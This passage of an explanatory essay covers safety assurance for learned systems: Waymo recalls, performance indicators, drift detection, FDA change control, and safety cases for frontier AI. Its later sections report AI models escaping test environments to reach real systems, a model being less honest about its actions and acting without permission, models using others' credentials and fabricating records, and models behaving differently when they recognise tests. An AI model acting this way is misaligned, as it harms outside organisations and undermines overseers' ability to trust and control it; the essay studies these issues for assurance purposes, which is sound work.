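| Closed freeway lanes | Cars entered closed work zones at least 13 times by June 2026 | Stopped freeway service in May and recalled 3,871 cars | Eleven more entries into closed lanes in October and November |
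| Police officer directing traffic | In May 2026 a car stopped for an officer, then drove on without permission and hit another vehicle | Completed an update on 6 November | No other such collision known to Waymo |

The school bus failures are the hardest to excuse. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, so the requirement was clear, and engineers can stage the scenario on a closed course with a hired bus. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes one car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Federal investigators have opened a query covering nearly 3,000 cars to examine whether the fix failed. Unless they find otherwise, the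 most likely explanation is that Waymo did not test the fix on enough different encounters with school buses.

The cars detected the water in the floods. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that on faster roads, the software could slow for standing water without stopping. The rule for what to do after detecting water was wrong, so better detection alone would not have helped. The car that the creek swept away was the second to enter high water in the city that month, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Waymo could have treated the first incident, 16 days earlier, as a warning.

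Closed lanes are a problem for Waymo's cars because crews close them with cones, patrol cars or construction trucks, in arrangements that nobody can list completely. Of the first 13 times the cars entered closed lanes, six were in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo tightened its operating limits after eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November, and that three days later cars entered closed lanes three more times. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. The variety of closures explains the first entries, but Waymo had already recalled its fleet for this problem and should have demanded much stronger evidence before returning to freeways.

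In the collision at the junction with the police officer, the car had recognised the officer's order to stop and obeyed it. The collision happened because the software did not keep the order in force once passing traffic hid the officer. Engineers could test the classifier on thousands of pictures of officers without finding this fault, since it appears only over several seconds. To find it, they need a closed-loop simulation in which something blocks the car's view.

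A single crash can be hard to judge. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child harder. Slowing by that much removes about seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy. Waymo's comparison may well be right about the braking, but a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph near a school with children about. Two federal agencies are investigating.

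Hardly any of these failures appear in the crash statistics. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, and no one was hurt in the closed lanes. Companies therefore need to count dangerous behaviour as well as crashes.

### Keeping the assurance case true

The safety standard UL 4600 calls such counts safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement with a limit, tied to a specific claim in the assurance case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is false or in doubt, and engineers must correct the system or the case.

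For the claim "the car stops for school buses", the indicator could be the number of times a car passes a bus with flashing lights, with a limit of zero. Crashes are a lagging indicator, because they count harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as the bus count or the number of objects a detector finds but can't confidently identify, give an earlier warning, but only if they are connected to harm.

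Incident reports let regulators and outside researchers check the company's own counts. US operators have had to report crashes of automated cars since 2021, and the UN rules will add duties elsewhere (see Section 8). But the US data are awkward to use. Teoh and colleagues had to remove duplicates to get from 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, and companies had blacked out some descriptions entirely. Jang found 112 crashes whose forms recorded an airbag deployment, but at least 20 of the written descriptions didn't mention it. Teoh and colleagues want compulsory mileage reports for each month and place, which would cost little and be very useful.

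A drift detector compares recent inputs with the training data so that engineers can find changes before they cause incidents. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) explains that when the inputs change, a model can get worse while its computer shows no sign of trouble. Suppose 2 percent of the training pictures show rain. In 5,000 independent new pictures, engineers would expect about 100 with rain, give or take 20. If they count 200, conditions have changed and they should check how well the network handles rain.

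Such a detector doesn't show whether the change matters. It can also miss changes that leave the pictures looking the same, such as a new law about when to stop. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of how companies monitor and audit models, and found many proposed designs but few tests in realistic use.

### Updating confidence from field data

Some researchers want to recalculate confidence in an assurance case continuously. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in a driving simulator with a network that detects traffic cones.

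Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, they are:

- Belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
- Disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
- Uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence, and it falls as evidence accumulates. The cone detector found 2,334 cones in its tests and missed 106, which gives the first row of the table below. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues then add some uncertainty because the test data might be poor, but the table does not include this addition.

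In operation, a monitor checks each picture and records a violation if the network misses too large a share of the cones within a set distance. After a batch of pictures, the method computes an opinion about the indicator and combines it with the previous opinion about the detector. Pictures without violations slowly increase belief, while violations carry an extra penalty that moves belief directly to disbelief.

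The other rows are illustrative and assume that the penalty moves a share of belief equal to the disbelief in the indicator. In the last row, that share is 20 ÷ 102, or about 0.2.

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Then 100 good pictures | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.001 |
| Or 80 good and 20 violations, simply added | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
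| The same 20 violations with the penalty | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.001 |

Simple addition barely changes the result, because the 2,440 cones from the tests outweigh 100 new pictures. That would be dangerous if the car had just driven into conditions the tests didn't cover. The penalty makes the drop obvious, so the method works well as a warning.

It is much less convincing as a measure of confidence. The first row treats the share of cones found, 0.956, as the degree of belief that the detector performs well enough, but the two are different. With 2,440 cones, the true share is probably between 94.8 and 96.4 percent. A belief of 0.956 is therefore too low if the requirement is 90 percent, which the detector almost certainly meets, and far too high if the requirement is 97 percent, which it almost certainly doesn't.

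The monitor also needs the cones' true positions. The simulator supplies them, but on a real road engineers would have to get them from another sensor or from people who label the pictures later.

A single figure for all conditions can hide a weakness in one of them, so *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses a separate opinion for each situation, such as rain at night with little wind. If the car estimates a 70 percent chance that it is raining, a failure counts as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 of a failure in dry weather.

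Suppose that a detector fails 50 times in 10,000 dry encounters and 10 times in 100 wet ones. The overall failure rate is 0.6 percent, but the rate in rain is 10 percent. If the company moves to a city where it rains 30 percent of the time, the expected rate rises to about 3.4 percent, which the combined figure would not have predicted. The method still depends on someone having listed rain as a condition, and adding conditions leaves less evidence for each situation.

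### Retesting after an update

When monitoring exposes a problem, engineers usually change the software or retrain the network. They then repeat the earlier tests, because a fix for one situation can worsen performance in another, and the average score does not reliably reveal this.

Suppose that the old network missed pedestrians in 100 of 10,000 stored pictures and the new one misses them in 90. If both networks fail on 50 of the same pictures, the new one has corrected 50 mistakes and introduced 40. The difference of 10 could easily be chance, and the 40 new failures might all involve wheelchair users, so engineers should look at each new failure before release.

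They also need to test the correction on new encounters. If they retrain the network on the 19 recorded school bus encounters, success on those same encounters is weak evidence that the car will stop for other buses. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car fails to stop for fewer than one bus in 1,000, they need about 3,000 varied encounters without a failure. A fleet might take a long time to meet that many buses, but simulation and staged tests can supply most of the encounters.

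The new version can then run alongside the old one without controlling the car, or control a few cars before it controls the rest. Waymo says it evaluates every new version against set acceptance criteria. The school bus and freeway recalls suggest that those criteria, or the tests behind them, were too weak for at least some corrections.

### Approving updates in advance

A medical device maker might want to retrain its software every few months, but a full review of each version could take longer. In 2022 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then release the changes described in the plan without a new application if it follows the plan.

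The FDA's guidance of December 2024 for devices with AI asks for three parts. For software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, they might contain the following:

| Part | What the maker must provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Specific changes that the maker can test | Retrain the network so that it also works with two more brands of scanner |
| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, with pass marks set in advance | Find at least 90% of bleeds on new scans from every brand, and withhold the update otherwise |
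| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the maker will control the risks | Results might get worse on old scanners, so test those separately |

The device must keep its intended use. A plan for a device that finds bleeds in adults can't cover a new version that looks for tumours. The maker generally has to apply again to make a significant change outside the plan or to the plan itself. It must also tell users what has changed.

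The main strength of this approach is that the maker commits to tests and pass marks before seeing the results. Regulators can also question a weak test before anyone relies on it. US carmakers don't need federal approval for an update, so Waymo didn't have to get anyone outside the company to agree beforehand on how it would show that its cars now stop for school buses.

But the plan works only if its tests can detect a drop in performance. If the software finds 92 percent of bleeds in a test with 500 bleeds, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, so a real drop of two points could go unnoticed. Small losses can also add up over several updates if the maker compares each version only with the one before, so it should also compare each version with the original.

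Frequent updates also increase the chance that a harmful one will pass testing. If a test wrongly passes one harmful update in 20, and a maker submits 20 harmful updates, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will reach patients. Reusing test scans makes this worse, because developers learn which changes raise the score on those scans. A careful plan therefore includes new test scans for each update and continued checks of results in hospitals after release.

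## Can these methods assure general-purpose AI models?

Every learned component described so far does one job, such as finding other aircraft or recommending an altitude. Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn from very broad data and can attempt almost any task a user describes. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, designers increasingly put them in self-driving vehicles and drones.

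General-purpose models may also be used in the cockpit. Ryan reports that EASA presented ten AI systems, chosen from 50 entries, at its AI Days in Cologne in September 2026. One of them, FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. "The pilot remains the decision-maker," Kairós says. The programme also covered research on large language models, which would suit this kind of work because they can read weather reports, airport notices and manuals.

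### How much of the earlier approach survives

Suppose a cockpit aid uses a language model to advise a crew where to divert in an emergency. The methods described earlier work much better for this aid than for a general assistant that works on a computer with internet access.

| What the methods need | Diversion aid | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded operational design domain | Yes, if designers restrict its inputs and outputs | No |
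| Representative tests | Partly, from past diversions | Hardly, because nobody can list its tasks |
| A stable component | Yes, with a frozen copy | Only until someone changes the model, its instructions or its tools |
| A simpler fallback | The crew's ordinary procedures | Stopping, which doesn't undo what it has done |

Engineers could describe the traffic detector's domain with a few measurable conditions, such as light and distance, but free text has no comparable list. A 20-word question drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible forms. Most are nonsense, but nobody can reduce the sensible ones to a few factors and test every pair. For the diversion aid, designers can bound the domain again by replacing free text with fixed fields for fuel, weather and runway length, and by letting the model choose only from a list of airports. The model might still have unrelated abilities,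 but the crew could not use them through this interface.

Testing is harder because there is often no agreed right answer. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often compare an AI system with people or older systems that nobody formally certified either. Suppose the aid agrees with a panel of captains on 450 of 500 past diversions. The other 50 could be the model's mistakes, the panel's mistakes or choices between equally good airports, so someone has to investigate each one.

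Lee and colleagues also warn that many applications depend on a model that an outside supplier can update without notice. An aircraft maker can avoid this by installing its own frozen copy. If it wants repeatable answers, it can also switch off random sampling (see Section 5). It would also have to freeze the standing instructions, reference documents and software tools supplied with the model, because changing any of them can change the model's answers. Even then, the first issue of ED-324 (see Section 8) would not cover a language model, because such models learn mainly by predicting the next word of existing text, not from labelled data.

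The fallback is the easiest part. If the aid stops working, flight crews can go back to FOR-DEC, a routine they can follow without a computer: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The routine offers less protection against wrong but persuasive advice, because a crew in an emergency may have no time to check the reasoning. EASA has warned about this weakness in relying on a human "in the loop".

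### Checking a model's advice with ordinary software

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes that designers treat a foundation model as an assistant whose work other software checks. The model turns sensor data into an explicit description of the surroundings, with objects, positions and rules that conventional programs can read. A "contract" specifies the conditions the model needs and the properties its output must have. If those conditions don't hold, the model should output "unknown" instead of guessing. Engineers test the system against the contracts, and a Simplex arrangement (see Section 3) takes over if something goes wrong in operation.

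For the diversion aid, a contract might require the chosen airport to be within range and have a long enough runway. Suppose the aircraft can fly another 400 nautical miles and needs 1,800 metres of runway.

| Airport | Distance | Runway | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 nautical miles | 1,500 m | Rejected: runway too short |
| B | 250 nautical miles | 2,500 m | Accepted |
| C | 450 nautical miles | 3,000 m | Rejected: out of range |

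If the model recommends A because it is nearest, a few lines of ordinary code will catch the mistake. But this check will miss a thunderstorm at B that the model left out of its weather summary. The problem is worse in a car, where a monitor that relied on the model's description would miss any pedestrian the model left out (see Section 3). The paper warns designers not to treat the description as unquestionable truth.

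The proposal is a research agenda, and its most convincing parts, such as Simplex, come from older work. It identifies unsolved problems, including how to show that the description matches the real world and how to combine test results with proofs. It is a good plan for tasks whose rules engineers can write down, but it does little to assure the judgement that makes a language model attractive.

### Assurance cases for the models themselves

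Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, face a broader question because they don't know what every customer will do with them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. One early type of argument, the "inability argument", was that the model can't do the harmful thing, such as help someone plan a serious cyberattack. This argument fails once a model becomes capable enough to do it.

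Lee and colleagues offer a more general toolkit. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types and provide templates for recurring problems, such as updating a model or deciding whether a measured risk is below a threshold. In their case study, they apply the method to a government system that evaluates bids for contracts. The study shows that people can use the templates on a real system. But a mistake in evaluating bids might lose a company a contract, so the study is weak evidence that the templates are rigorous enough for safety-critical systems such as aircraft, where a mistake could kill people.

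Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. Developers tend to test a finished model, find no serious problem and conclude that it is safe to deploy. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to deploy because its makers reduced known dangers throughout the design, and tests are only part of the evidence for its safety. Feakins and colleagues found that one published template goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect the two.

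They want developers to identify hazards before training begins and use them to guide development. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons could change the training data. Their case study covers weapons and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. It builds on theoretical sketches, so it illustrates the method without testing it on a real model.

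The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. That is a good answer in principle, but the Nimrod case shows how easily people can write a safety case without collecting that evidence.

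### Staged training and release at OpenAI

In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" capability would need safeguards even during development.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The next month, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run while it checked behaviour and safeguards in smaller runs.

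OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each rise in capability adds complexity, making aviation's rigour hard to match. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes what staff can let models reach.

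| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A closed environment with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff's practical work, which can include company code and the wider internet | The model's own good behaviour, limits built into the system, and monitoring |
| External deployment | The work of customers and the public | The model's own good behaviour, limits built into the system, and monitoring in most settings |

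These checks have stopped at least one release, that of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission.

Starting with small training runs resembles the way test pilots gradually widen an aircraft's speed range, but it provides weaker evidence because a larger run produces a different model, whereas the pilots are still flying the same aircraft. Lee and colleagues note that a model's behaviour can change qualitatively with scale, so a small run might not reveal a problem in a large one.

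OpenAI's fallback is to stop the model. IT之家 reports that a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone must first decide to give that order. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert involved a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had 30 minutes to either establish that it was a false alarm or pause the work.

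Engineers could calculate the last safe moment to brake for the car in Section 3, but no comparable formula exists for a model that might be working inside someone else's computer. The monitors also consist partly of AI models, so they are too complex for Simplex.

### Isolating the test

Engineers clamp a rocket to its stand and clear the area so that a failed test harms only their own equipment. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who compares the Hugging Face incident to a new aircraft falling on bystanders during a test flight.

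Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed three in July and the fourth in September. Each model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so using several tests gave no independent protection against a setup error.

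Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' behaviour, including their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had run the models without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard for such tests, which made isolation more important. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*.

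The claim that the test environment is isolated needs its own evidence. Before each test, engineers should try to reach the outside world from within the environment, and people who did not build it should repeat the check. During the test, the engineers should also watch the boundary and stop the test if anything crosses it.

Finding a failure afterwards is much harder. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

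One successful check isn't enough either. In September, a research model gained limited internet access even though OpenAI had already tightened its environments. OpenAI then barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, according to Jaspreet Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually search for ways out of its environments. This is sensible because the barriers have to withstand models that strong.

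Isolation can't protect outsiders when testers deliberately provide internet access. The UK AI Security Institute had provided it in a separate test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Such a test needs strict limits on what the model may do and someone ready to stop it.

### When a component can recognise a test

An isolated test differs from real operation, and engineers normally ask what faults each difference could hide. A capable language model might also recognize from artificial data or an obstacle that looks planted that it is being tested, and act differently as a result, which a pedestrian detector does not do.

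Conventional software can also behave differently during tests if someone programs it to. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Investigators could look for that rule in the code, but they can't read a language model's weights in the same way.

The formula from Section 4 shows how much evidence this could invalidate. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and 3,000 independent tests reveal no misbehaviour.

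| Share of tests the model recognises | Highest rate of misbehaviour in service still consistent with the results, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Half | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| All | No limit |

Models can also behave more safely in real use than in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how testers will judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's guess about the purpose of a test partly explains the difference. In the fourth Anthropic incident, the model believed that the outside system was part of the exercise. A model that thinks the situation is not real may take more risks, so a mistaken belief that it is in a test could be a hazard in service.

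OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so tests can still help developers choose between two models or notice that a new one is worse, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests are much less useful for estimating how often a model will misbehave in service, the figure an assurance case needs.

OpenAI is trying to make its tests more realistic by having models continue real conversations, with personal details removed. But when the task involves software tools, another model has to invent the tools' responses, and inconsistencies can reveal that it is a test. OpenAI also uses AI auditors that keep changing a task to provoke bad behaviour. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating lost records. Such searches can uncover rare failures, but they can't show how common those failures are, because the auditors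 choose difficult cases.

Developers can also measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking this recognition and setting limits that block further progress. One way to detect it is to read the model's written reasoning. Under the guidelines, the automated graders used in training would not see that reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to conceal it.

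Feakins and colleagues' approach helps here, because evidence about how developers trained a model doesn't depend on how it behaves in a final test. But developers can't yet predict a model's behaviour from its training well enough to do without such tests. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list of known risks. His doubt is reasonable, because inferring failure rates in service from test results does not carry over well to general-purpose models, although hazard analysis, change control and verified isolation do.

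In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, whose work is to complement the company's safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims Apollo will examine:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
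- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about detection matters most, because seeing no subversion in tests or internal use means little if monitors would have missed it. Apollo's team of six has four months to do the work and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it gives the assessors less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.
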